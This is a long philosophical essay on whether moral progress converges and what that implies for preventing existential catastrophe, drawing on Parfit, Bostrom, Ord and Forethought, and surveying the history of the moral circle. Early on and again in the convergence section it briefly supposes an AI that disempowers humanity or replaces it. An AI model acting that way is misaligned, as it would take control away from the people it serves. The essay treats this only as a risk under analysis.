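# Will moral progress converge on what matters? What the answer implies for preventing existential catastrophe

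## The argument from moral progress to preventing catastrophe

Moral progress is change for the better in moral beliefs, conduct or institutions. One can improve without the others. A legislature may abolish slavery while most citizens still think it permissible, and a person may decide that factory farming is wrong but keep buying its products. Many thinkers have held that such change has a direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Progress* describes the Enlightenment view that history tends toward freedom. The idea still has defenders. Hanno Sauer's book *Moral Teleology* (2023), for example, argues that certain mechanisms consistently drive societies toward moral improvement.

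Since the 1980s some philosophers have joined this old hope to a newer fear, that humanity might destroy itself, or fix its future beyond repair, before moral progress has gone very far. Together the hope and the fear support a conclusion about what to do now. Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. Some moral views are better than others.
2. More intelligence, more time and more attention to moral questions move societies toward the better views.
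3. The movement ends in roughly the same place from many different starting points.
4. People who get there will act on what they find.
5. Extinction, or a state in which one set of values controls the future for good, would stop the process permanently.

Preventing extinction and lock-in therefore comes first, and most other questions about what a good future contains can wait for people better placed to answer them.

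If the first four premises hold, a society that survives with its values still open to revision will eventually reach a very good outcome, almost regardless of what it believes today. The argument depends heavily on convergence (premise 3), which often goes unstated. Without convergence, surviving societies could reach many different outcomes, some far better than others, and work to improve those outcomes would compete with work to help societies survive.

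### Catastrophe, lock-in, realism and expected value

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord includes extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent dystopia. Even the Black Death does not qualify. It killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, as Ord recalled on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020), but civilisation there did not collapse. People could also survive an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an article from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of an artificial intelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value, but keeps our species alive much as we keep giant pandas.

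Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values controls the future for a very long time and nobody can revise it. For example, the founders of a world government might write their creed into its constitution and leave machines to enforce it forever. If the creed is monstrous, the lock-in is itself an existential catastrophe, but the case is less clear for a decent creed with a serious flaw, such as giving no weight to animal suffering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition of existential risk requires a "permanent and drastic" destruction of potential, and a creed that forfeits a tenth of what the future could have been worth may not qualify. The argument is therefore ambiguous about whether preventing such a lock-in also comes first.

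Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants. Almost everyone in the ancient world thought slavery was justifiable, and a realist holds that they were mistaken, just as people were mistaken in thinking the sun circled the earth. Moral anti-realism denies that there are such truths. The form most relevant here holds that what is valuable depends on what someone values. An anti-realist can still condemn ancient slavery, either by her own values or by the values slaveholders would have held if they had been better informed and had thought the matter through. Realists and anti-realists can therefore both accept premise 1, though they mean different things by "better".

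Expected value is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An example in *Beyond Existential Risk* also shows why convergence matters. In the example, small terrorist groups have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 per cent. A strong world government would eliminate the risk but permanently impose some authoritarian control, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at every later time. If the uncontrolled future has a value of 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the world government and 1 × 95 = 95 with it. The world government is therefore the worse choice, even though someone following a rule of minimising existential risk would choose it.

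Now suppose that later generations would reliably conclude by reasoning that the authoritarian arrangement was wrong, and would have the power to undo it. The 5 per cent loss would then last some centuries out of a possible future of hundreds of millions of years, and the world government would easily be the better choice. The choice therefore depends on whether a surviving civilisation would correct its own flaws.

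### The evidence each premise needs

The main evidence for a link between better thinking and better morals (premise 2) is the historical record of who has gained or lost moral standing, and why. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* observes that past moralities will differ less from ours the closer they are to the present, whatever the direction of change. This growing resemblance therefore does not show that morals improved. The causes of past change also matter, because a cause that has stopped operating gives no reason to expect more. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* notes that much moral progress came from disenfranchised groups who organised and built coalitions, which beings trained to endorse their own situation could hardly do.

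Convergence is a claim about where moral reflection ends, so a different kind of evidence is relevant. Psychologists can study whether information and discussion narrow moral disagreement, and philosophers can work out what realism and anti-realism each imply about convergence. If realism is true, different inquirers at least have a common target to approach, but if anti-realism is true, people who start with different values may have nothing to bring them together beyond whatever they already share.

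Whether people act on what they learn about morality depends partly on their motives and partly on power. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes an immortal dictator who learns what is morally valuable and does not care. If moral knowledge does compel action, he might refuse to learn it so that he can keep his current preferences. Even a society of sincere inquirers may lose out to rivals with worse values. *What the Moral Truth might be makes no difference*, a forum essay, argues that the truth of a moral theory has little to do with how competitive its adherents are. Arguments on the other side include Paul Christiano's 2013 argument that altruists would gain influence over the long run.

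Extinction ends moral progress for the species that goes extinct. The claim that lock-in would be permanent needs an argument, because every regime and creed so far has been open to revision or overthrow. The question for premise 5 is whether new technology, especially advanced AI, would let a ruler or institution escape the usual causes of decay.

### From Parfit to Ord

In *How both human history, and the history of ethics, may be just beginning*, the closing section of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people see the largest difference between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors could rebuild and nearly all of civilisation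 might still lie ahead.

For Parfit, part of what lay ahead was possible progress in ethics. *On What Matters*, a London Review of Books review of his later work, quotes him calling non-religious ethics "the youngest and the least advanced" of the sciences. He held that belief in God had prevented the free development of moral reasoning, and that a majority had only recently come to disbelieve openly. Because nobody could yet predict whether people would come to agree in ethics as they do in mathematics, he concluded that "it is not irrational to have high hopes".

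This sentence claims rather little, since a hope can be rational at odds of one in ten. Even so, Rosen (2013), in *Non-Religious Ethics?*, doubts the diagnosis behind it, that religion blocked moral reasoning. The dominant tradition in Western Christianity took God's commands to coincide with what human reason can recognise as good. Secular people also disagree among themselves about life and death, justice and equality. Rosen regards the shift from ancient acceptance of slavery to modern condemnation as a huge improvement, but the ancients agreed with one another about slavery too, so it is hard to say that agreement increased. A society may therefore move toward better views without any general movement toward consensus, so one of premises 2 and 3 can be true without the other.

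Parfit came to put more weight on agreement, treating convergence as evidence for moral truth as well as something to hope for. In *On What Matters*, as Rosen reports, he wrote that a failure to resolve our moral disagreements would give us reasons to doubt that there are any true principles.

Bostrom's "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) argues that we may not now know, at least in any detail, which outcomes would count as a great success for humanity, and that our present theories of value may be confused. Bostrom infers that there is great value in preserving, and if possible improving, humanity's ability to recognise what is valuable and act on it. An existential catastrophe would destroy that ability. He also proposes a rule of thumb he calls Maxipok: when acting for the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential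 catastrophe.

The argument from ignorance does not rely on a forecast that moral views will converge. But Maxipok is good advice only if the futures that avoid catastrophe do not differ much in value, or if nobody can affect which of them comes about. In a comment quoted in *Beyond Existential Risk*, Bostrom also gives a reason to think these futures would not differ much: many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". This claim is much bolder than the argument from ignorance, and it does rely on convergence.

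Ord turned these ideas into a sequence of tasks. He argues that humanity should first reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, which he puts at one in six over the next hundred years, and keep it low before entering what he calls the long reflection, a period for working out what the best future would be. He allows that beginning to reflect now would do no harm, but says safety is the task of our time and "the rest can wait". *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes his related reason for centring his definitions on humanity, which is that humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and moral argument.

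Ord's case for urgency is in slight tension with premise 2. He argues that humanity is in danger because its power has grown enormously while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". By wisdom he means the ability to make good decisions about humanity's future, which covers prudence and coordination as well as moral insight, so moral beliefs might have improved even if wisdom in this sense did not. But if centuries of growing knowledge have made civilisation so little more prudent, intelligence and time are evidently not enough by themselves, and how people use them must matter too.

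### The confident and the modest version

These texts contain two arguments that are easy to confuse. The confident version is that civilisation will probably converge on the correct moral view, or something close to it, if it survives with its options open. The modest version is only that our successors will know more than we do, and that we should leave them able to use that knowledge.

Michael Dickens defends a strong form of the convergence claim in *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* (2026), on his blog Philosophical Multicore. He expects that discovering facts could eventually remove almost all moral disagreement. For example, some people prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness, and he thinks that dispute would end if we knew how to compare experiences directly. But he sees no way for facts to settle whether anything besides experience can be good or bad, or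 whether all beings' experiences matter equally. And even if altruists come to agree, the people in power may not act on the result. His greatest worry about a future under human control is that most of them will not care to help others.

The modest version requires only that later people are more likely than we are to get moral questions right. Yudkowsky, for example, says that he is unsure of the moral status of chimpanzees and can easily imagine a later civilisation that regards them as definitely people and condemns us for how we let them die. One can take that possibility seriously without predicting that verdict or supposing that every civilisation would reach the same one.

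Ord uses reasoning of this kind against the view that perhaps humanity should not continue. Some philosophers hold that creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good, which can suggest that a long future would be bad overall. Ord replies that this view may be wrong. If humanity survives and later becomes sure the view is right, it can still choose a peaceful end, whereas nobody can reverse extinction.

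To illustrate the option's value, suppose the long-run future is equally likely to have a value of +100 or −100. If nobody can find out which or do anything about it, survival has an expected value of zero. If our successors will find out, and will end things peacefully in the bad case, the expected value is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. If they stop only one bad future in ten, it falls to 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.9 × (−100) = 5.

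The last figure may be more accurate than the one before it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, another forum post, objects that the inhabitants of a dystopia are very unlikely to have the ability or motivation to reflect carefully on whether it should go on. People are therefore least likely to use the option in the worlds where it would be worth most. The modest version doesn't require convergence, but it still requires successors who are willing and able to act on what they learn.

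The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Precipice* argues that extinction is only one of the irreversible states humanity could enter, and that by surviving we accept some risk of being locked into a terrible state with no early escape. The reviewer thinks a full calculation might still favour avoiding extinction, though perhaps by a narrow margin. Bostrom's argument starts from ignorance about value, but enough of that ignorance undercuts his conclusion. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint without peer review, argues that under a strong form of ignorance about whether the future has positive value at all, reducing existential risk is less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

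Ord has another argument, which doesn't depend on predicting later moral opinion. In *Toby Ord on why the long-term future of humanity matters* (Wiblin 2017), he said that several ethical traditions already agree that the destruction of humanity would be among the worst things that could happen. Agreement on what to do first might be enough for now, even if people never agree on final values. But according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the agreement is less complete than Ord suggests. Those who see no good in creating happy lives could regard a peaceful extinction as acceptable, or even welcome, but a permanent dystopia would be very bad on nearly every view, including theirs. There is therefore wider agreement on preventing a terrible lock-in than on preventing extinction, and a policy based on that wider agreement would not treat all existential risks alike.

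## What it would mean for moral views to converge

The claim that moral views will converge can combine up to four claims: that people will come to agree, that the view they agree on will be correct, that they will want to act on it, and that all this will hold for a particular group. The group might be one culture, all humans, or anything able to reason, including aliens and artificial intelligences. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. People in the ancient world largely agreed that slavery was acceptable, and they were wrong. An immortal dictator who learned what is valuable but didn't care would have an accurate view that never affected his conduct.

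Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, uses the term WAM-convergence for moral convergence that is "widespread, accurate, and motivational". This means that under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to see correctly what makes a future good, and their wish for such a future would significantly affect what they do. Conditions are reasonably good if they are free of what the essay calls blockers, which include extinction, early lock-in, a future shaped by evolutionary competition instead of anyone's choices, and false factual beliefs that spread because they are unusually catchy. Forethought's summary of the essay describes decision-makers who avoid all major moral mistakes, which is a high standard of accuracy. But only people with power count, so one person could be enough. If the thesis is right,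 even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is valuable and bringing it about, and a surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

Convergence can also be partial, meaning that some meaningful fraction of people, weighted by their power, reach the correct view and want to spend most of their resources on promoting the good. The fraction could be as small as one in a million, in which case this minority would have to bargain with everybody else.

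In both forms, people are motivated by the good *de dicto*, which means they want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Alice, who helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing to do. If she would switch after learning that something else was better, she wants the good *de dicto*. If she would carry on helping the poor, she wants the good *de re*, meaning that she wants a particular thing which happens to be good. Philosophers have often found the *de dicto* motive unattractive, and Bernard Williams's work is the usual starting point for the charge that it makes a fetish of morality. For example, a man who visits his sick friend because visiting is best seems to care too little about the friend himself. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that if only a narrow range of futures is very good, it would be a coincidence for people to reach one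 without trying to. Wanting good things *de re* works well only while the things people already want remain the best ones available.

The strength of the argument for preventing catastrophe depends on which beings would converge. *Convergence and Compromise* distinguishes three possibilities: almost nobody converges, humans converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or a good share of all three converge. An unsigned early draft, *Should we expect moral convergence?*, points out that under the broadest convergence, other beings could find the moral truth without us. If a pandemic killed every human but spared other mammals, intelligence might evolve again in the next billion years, and the new species might have as good a chance as ours of finding that truth. Aliens might settle the part of the universe we would have reached, or AI systems that replaced us might converge on the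 truth themselves. In each case human extinction would not end moral progress, contrary to premise 5 of the argument. The argument is therefore strongest if only humans converge. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider human-only convergence less plausible than either extreme, because they doubt that shared human preferences are strong enough to bring people to exactly the same view. Something in the world itself would have to bring them there, such as much better arguments for the correct view, and that would presumably attract other reasoners too.

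### Power, path dependence and drift

The early draft also describes power convergence, an alternative to moral convergence. It considers a wide variety of "sufficiently good" civilisations, meaning those that get through the next thousand years without extinction, unrecoverable collapse or an AI dictatorship. Under moral convergence, these civilisations end up with roughly the correct preferences. Under power convergence, they also end up alike, but with preferences and beliefs that serve economic power, technological power, population size or something else unrelated to what is good.

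Path dependence means that the values a civilisation ends up with depend significantly and predictably on the conditions of its early development. The draft does not count cases where starting values determine final values through a process too chaotic to forecast. The draft also distinguishes a weak version of the claim, about civilisations in general, from a strong version, about sufficiently good ones. Only the strong version threatens the argument for preventing catastrophe, because that argument relies on a good outcome only for civilisations that survive with their values open to revision.

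The remaining possibility is a random walk, in which final values are basically a matter of chance. Improving values today could improve the distant future under path dependence, but under a random walk the improvement probably won't last. According to the draft, we could ignore this possibility when deciding what to do if random values were as likely to produce a good outcome as an equally bad one. But on many moral views, there are more ways for a world to go badly than to go well, or bad things count for more than good ones.

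Even if everyone alive came to share the same moral views, those views could still depend on the path history took. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?*, a forum essay, guesses that the present period, with its many actors and moral outlooks, will give way to an equilibrium with much more uniform outlooks. It adds that this transition involves many contingent facts. If so, a slightly different transition might lead to an equally uniform world with different values.

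One could define the correct moral view as whatever humanity would in fact converge on, so that agreement would guarantee accuracy. An objection in the notes at the start of the early draft is that people can influence what they converge on. If doing A would lead everyone to approve of A, and doing B would lead everyone to approve of B, then by this definition, doing either one would make it right.

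The Mormon Church's abandonment of polygamy is a useful test of these definitions. According to Forethought, polygamy was a defining and religiously endorsed practice of the Church, and the US federal government put intense pressure on the Church to end it. In 1890 the Church's president, Wilford Woodruff, reported a divine revelation that the Church should prohibit polygamy, and it did. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

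So the Church came to agree with the rest of the country about polygamy, at first only outwardly but later, it seems, sincerely. But the federal government could have applied the same pressure if it had been wrong about marriage, so even someone certain that polygamy is wrong learns very little from the episode about whether reflection leads people to reject it. Some members of the Church may have thought the question through, but the timing shows that the change didn't require them to. Britain similarly pressed many countries to abolish slave trading and slave ownership. That pressure spread a view that almost everyone now regards as correct, but it did so because Britain happened to favour that view by then.

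### The argument from present agreement

People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are worth having. Many apparently moral disputes are really about facts. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. But this may not mean that humanity already shares its basic values or is most of the way to convergence.

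Moorhouse and MacAskill object that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people can agree on them without agreeing on purposes. Hedonists, who think wellbeing consists of good and bad experiences, favour curing a painful disease. So do people who think wellbeing consists in getting what one wants, though neither group regards health as good in itself. Once a civilisation has all the health and wealth it can use, and can redesign minds, the two groups will favour different things. A life optimised for pleasure might approach undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left, which could make it worse by the standard of satisfied desires.

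Philosophers built theories of wellbeing to fit common intuitions about familiar cases, which is a reason to expect the theories to agree about those cases whether or not they agree about others. Forethought compares the theories to mathematical curves that pass through the same few points but take wildly different values elsewhere.

The same may be true of moral views generally. Suppose the adherents of two views each list the improvements they want, in order of priority. Both lists begin with ending easily curable diseases and then extreme poverty, but at some point, perhaps very far from the present world, they diverge. The shared items at the top may cover everything that anyone can do this century, which is a good reason to cooperate now, but we can infer little from them about how much further the lists agree. People probably also agree less than they say they do, since those with unusual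 moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate with others.

*Convergence and Compromise* compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk 10 metres in any direction must still be close together, but this gives little reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles. If their directions differ by one degree, they are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, which may be the only reason people's moral views are now close. In another version, the walkers wander at random, and the expected distance between two of them grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection puts them ten times as far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect technology to widen the gaps between moral views, because people may alter their own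 minds in different ways and rely on AI advisers with different training.

The picture is misleading if the ground slopes. Suppose everyone walks a tenth of the remaining way to a single low point each day. Two walkers who start 100 miles apart will be about half a mile apart after fifty days. If each walker also takes a random step every day, they still end up near the low point, at a typical distance of a little over twice the length of one step, however long they walk. If there are several low points, walkers come together only if they start in the same valley, which is path dependence.

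People could be close together after walking 10 metres whether the ground is flat, has one valley or has several. Present agreement is therefore only weak evidence that moral views will converge. The walkers aren't evidence against convergence either, because the analogy assumes level ground. Better evidence would be people who began with very different moral views and came to agree by thinking, without anyone forcing them.

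### How exact the agreement must be

Even if reflection brings people's moral views close together, they may not be close enough. That depends on how quickly a future loses value as it departs from the ideal, and *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the loss is very quick. The paper defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A eutopia achieves at least 90 per cent of that future's value, and a mostly-great future achieves at least 50 per cent. These percentages are defined by gambles, so a future has 50 per cent of the value if having it for certain is exactly as good as equal chances of the best feasible future and extinction.

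By this measure it isn't obvious that great futures are rare. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at any time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with war gone, nature restored and minimal suffering among animals and artificial beings. In the forum summary *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and finm (Moorhouse's username) (2025) compare this utopia with a gamble that has a 10 per cent chance of a truly best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the utopia, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken.

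A society could make a grave mistake without any of its members noticing, and often no option is safe on every reasonable moral view. If the value of a population is the sum of its members' wellbeing, a small and blissful civilisation may forgo nearly everything it could have achieved. But if only wellbeing above some critical level counts, a vast civilisation of modestly happy people may be the one that falls short. Digital minds present a similar problem. People might own them and use them as software when they deserve much better. Or people might give them full voting rights and so hand control to a fast-growing population that doesn't share human values, which on some views would lose most of what matters.

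Moorhouse and MacAskill model this by treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is 0.021. With five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 regardless of the others, the average score is 0.5 but the expected product is 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034. The best feasible future, which they place at the 99.9th percentile for this example, scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of that.

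On this model, people who agree about most moral questions may still produce a future that is poor by one another's standards. Suppose a society handles four of five questions almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 on each of those factors but 0.1 on the fifth. It achieves 0.95⁴ × 0.1, or about 8 per cent, of the possible value. To reach 50 per cent with equal scores on every factor, it would need 0.87 on each of five factors, or 0.97 on each of twenty.

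These results depend heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. Moorhouse notes in a comment on the forum summary that correlation between factors can raise the expected value of the future even if no single factor improves on average. If all five factors always take the same score, the expected product is one-sixth, more than five times its value under independence, and about 13 per cent of futures are mostly great. Someone who believes in convergence will expect this kind of correlation, since a society that reasons well about population ethics will probably reason well about digital minds too. So the model shows how much value would be lost if errors were independent, but not whether they will be.

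Carl Shulman raises another difficulty in the same discussion. If value is so fragile, people will still get many other factors wrong after any improvement. Raising the value of the future from a ten-billionth of the optimum to a billionth is a tenfold gain, but the future would still lose almost all of its possible value. He infers that far more is at stake in worlds where things tend to go right, for example because of better reasoning and bargaining. MacAskill answers that this depends on the number of factors. He grants the point if there are 100, but if there are five, a society might already have four right.

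### Bounded and unbounded views

*No Easy Eutopia* also makes an argument that does not use factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view fussy if few likely futures come close to the best by its standards, and easygoing if many do. They then ask how value grows with the resources a civilisation uses.

On an unbounded view, there is no limit to how good a world can be. The most plausible unbounded views are roughly linear, so twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible. If the best uses of resources are far better than nearly all others, as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, a civilisation would also have to use those galaxies in almost exactly the right way to achieve most of what is possible. They cite a preliminary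 survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak evidence for a claim about minds nobody has built yet, but they also argue that uncertainty alone about how much the uses differ in value has a similar effect.

On a bounded view, value approaches a ceiling. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, the view behaves like a linear one in practice. The universe is probably so large that humanity can change its total value only slightly, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. A view is easygoing only if it puts a low ceiling on the difference that humanity itself makes.

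Even then, much depends on how the view combines good and bad things. For example, a view might value *x* units of good at *x*/(1 + *x*), which can never exceed 1, and *x* units of bad at −*x*/(1 + *x*). Suppose a mixed world has 10 units of good and 1 of bad, while a pure world has 5 units of good and no bad. If the formulas are applied to goods and bads separately, the mixed world scores 0.91 − 0.50 = 0.41 and the pure world scores 0.83, so the pure world is better. If the bad is subtracted from the good first, the mixed world scores 0.90 and is better.

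Counting goods and bads separately makes a view extremely fussy about bads. If a common-sense utopia around one star achieves at least half the maximum possible value, then by symmetry one star system's worth of bad things gets at least halfway to the lower bound. A civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars would then fail to be mostly great if one part in 10²² of it were bad. Counting goods and bads jointly does produce an easygoing view, but it has an odd implication. If good and bad exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, adding a single happy star system would take the future from no better than extinction to mostly great.

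OscarD, a commenter on the summary, proposes avoiding that oddity by multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that levels off, so that one more happy star system hardly changes anything. MacAskill accepts that this works and credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with the original idea. But he thinks the view would probably favour near-term extinction, because it limits how good a future can be but not how bad, so a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of an excellent one.

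### The case for a wide target

Every view in this survey has some implication that is hard to accept. On the unbounded linear view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this looks fanatical, but find the implications of easygoing views harder to accept. Someone who trusts the judgement that the guaranteed utopia is better more than any abstract principle about adding up value could reasonably disagree, and conclude that near-best futures are a wide target.

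Uncertainty between moral views can also make more futures count as mostly great, but this depends on how the views are compared. *No Easy Eutopia* considers a person who divides her confidence equally among an unbounded view that gives the utopia a value of 0.0001 and two bounded views that give it 0.8. The average is 0.53, just enough for a mostly-great future, if the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Someone averaging this way would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view by a factor of a billion around the 1920s, when astronomers learned that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill find that absurd and think the unbounded view should, if anything, have more weight than the others.

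Another argument for a wide target is that people need to agree on only some questions. A commenter on *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, an Alignment Forum post, expects a lot of convergence on whether enslaving people is wrong and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, and adds that individuals can settle questions like the second for themselves. If most lasting disagreements are like the one about ice cream, a free and tolerant society could be close to ideal without resolving them. This seems right for many choices about how to live. But individuals can't settle for themselves how many people there should be, or whether a digital mind can be property, because one person's choice on these questions decides the matter for someone else.

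In the Effective Altruism Forum's *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse lists some moral views on which a great future is easier to reach. One is the view of a person who wants her own neighbourhood to go as she likes and the rest of the universe to avoid anything repugnant. He also warns that a future with a low percentage of the best feasible value need not be bleak. A world with a hundred-thousandth of that value could still be far better than ours, and its joy and freedom would be real.

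Another participant in the thread accepts that the target is narrow but questions whether to aim at it. *No Easy Eutopia* compares reaching a near-best future to sailing to a small, distant island. The participant instead pictures society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters, and thinks the crew should improve the ship so that it reliably moves toward better ones. That crew might never find the island, but a crew that steers for it will probably miss it too, since Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves think full convergence is unlikely.

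An outcome is not unlikely just because few of the possible arrangements would produce it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers tried to build them. The early draft considers an argument that extremely good arrangements of matter are so rare among all possible arrangements that we would need extraordinary evidence to expect one. It replies that any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of 1 in 52 factorial, yet someone who looks at the cards immediately becomes confident of their order. However, engineers could tell whether their machines flew, while a civilisation with a mistaken view of what is valuable might have no comparable test, and its members could be entirely satisfied with the result.

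## Who has gained and lost moral standing in history

A being has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake. The moral circle of a person or society is the set of beings they treat as having moral standing. The image comes from the Irish historian W. E. H. Lecky, in *History of European Morals from Augustus to Charlemagne* (1869). Lecky wrote that benevolent feeling at first takes in only the family, then spreads to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations and all humanity, and finally affects how people treat animals. The philosopher Peter Singer opened *The Expanding Circle* (1981) with this passage, and his book popularized the circle as a way of describing moral progress.

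Lecky thought that different ages shared a moral tendency, not that they agreed about right and wrong. His preface separates the moral standard, meaning how far an age demands and practises the virtues it recognises, from the moral type, meaning the relative importance it gives each virtue. A Roman of Pliny's time, a Tudor Englishman and a Victorian would all have called humanity a virtue, but Romans who thought so still watched gladiators kill each other. People can therefore agree about virtues and still differ enormously in what they permit.

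### Why one circle is a poor measure

Picturing moral concern as a single circle suggests that beings lie at different distances from its centre and that concern reaches the nearest ones first. *The hidden complexity of "moral circles"*, a forum essay, objects that there is no obvious way to rank all classes of beings by distance. Someone may care more about her dog than about a stranger abroad, and more about the stranger than about a pig. Caring more about one group also may not lead people to care more about another. Concern also comes in degrees. A law that forbids beating a horse but lets its owner slaughter it gives the horse some standing, though much less than a person has.

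Moral beliefs and conduct can change separately, so it also matters which of them the circle describes. In the essay's example, John thinks animals don't matter but is vegan because he believes cruelty to animals encourages cruelty to people. Mary thinks animals matter but eats them because changing her diet is too much effort. If the circle consists of attitudes, only Mary's includes animals, and if it consists of behaviour, only John's does. The Moral Expansiveness Scale, a questionnaire psychologists use to measure moral circles, partly mixes the two by combining in one item the concern an entity deserves, the respondent's obligation to ensure its welfare, and her sense of personal responsibility for how others treat it.

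A change in the law can also make the change in treatment look larger than it was. The United States abolished slavery in 1865, but Southern states then leased convicts, most of them black, to plantations and mines.

### The record of expansion

The six changes in the table are among the most commonly cited examples of moral progress. The dates mark legal or political landmarks, which are easier to date than changes in belief.

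| Practice | Landmark dates | What changed | How widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal slavery | Britain legislates for most of its empire, 1833; United States, 1865; Brazil, 1888; Saudi Arabia, 1962; Mauritania, 1981 | Law and belief almost completely, conduct less | Virtually every state has ended legal ownership of people, but the International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people were in forced labour in 2021 |
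| Exclusion of women from voting | New Zealand, 1893; United States, 1920; France, 1944; Switzerland, 1971 | Law almost completely, belief widely | Women can vote in nearly every country that holds elections, though many of those elections are not free |
| Judicial torture (torture as a lawful way to obtain evidence) | Prussia, 1754; France, 1780s; UN convention, 1984 | Law almost completely, conduct much less | More than 170 states have joined the convention, but police and security services in many of them still torture |
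| Colonial rule | India, 1947; UN declaration, 1960; most of Africa by 1975 | Political control, law and belief | About 750 million people lived in dependent territories in 1945; fewer than 2 million live in those the UN now lists |
| Punishment of same-sex relations | France, 1791; England and Wales, 1967; India, 2018 | Law, belief and conduct in some regions | About a third of countries still treat them as a crime |
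| Cruelty to animals | Britain protects cattle and horses, 1822; European Union ban on barren battery cages, 2012 | Law and belief, with conduct toward pets improving more than conduct toward farmed animals | Many countries forbid cruelty, usually with exemptions for ordinary farming |

Slavery is the strongest case of convergence, because almost every society that practised it outlawed it and hardly anyone now defends it. The end of colonial rule was nearly as widespread, but it transferred power to new governments, some of which gave their citizens few rights. Acceptance of same-sex relations is recent and regional, and it can reverse. In 2025 a court of appeal in Trinidad and Tobago restored a law against gay sex that a lower court had struck down in 2018, and Burkina Faso made same-sex relations a crime for the first time.

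Nearly all the dates in the table fall after 1750, a fairly short period in some five thousand years of recorded history. The six changes are also not independent, because the same countries often led and campaigners learned from earlier campaigns. They are therefore weaker evidence of a general law of moral progress than six independent changes would be.

### The narrowing circle

A list of successes can't show whether they outnumber the failures. In *The Narrowing Circle* (2012), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that accounts of an expanding moral circle leave out the beings that have lost standing. According to Gwern, people call it progress when the circle grows, but say that any beings they have since excluded never counted or never existed.

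Gods have lost the most moral standing. Ancient Greeks consulted oracles on matters of state, and Herodotus tells of a messenger who met Pan on the road and heard him complain that the messenger's city was neglecting him. The citizens took the report seriously and made amends. Today even believers seldom let a spirit's wishes block anything profitable. Some Icelanders will delay a construction project for the sake of elves, but the builders eventually go ahead. Animals that people once held sacred, such as snakes, lost their protection along with the gods. Medieval courts also put rats and insects on trial and sometimes acquitted them.

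The dead have lost standing too, and Gwern concludes that "there has never been a worse time to be dead". In many societies people fed their ancestors, performed rituals for them and kept the family estate intact for their sake. Most people in rich countries now can't name their great-grandparents. Courts limit how long the dead can control their property, and Europeans once ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint.

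The moral standing of infants and fetuses has risen and fallen. The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest law code, required a father to kill a badly deformed newborn. Later Roman law forbade infanticide, but the Christian writer Tertullian complained that people broke this law with more impunity than any other. Historians disagree about how common infanticide was in Greece. One estimates that Athenians may have abandoned up to a fifth of newborn girls, while another thinks a rate that high was demographically impossible. Early Christians banned infanticide but seem to have tolerated some abortion. The Catholic Church now regards abortion as murder, though many states permit it. Infants are much safer than they were in antiquity, but it is hard to find a steady trend for fetuses.

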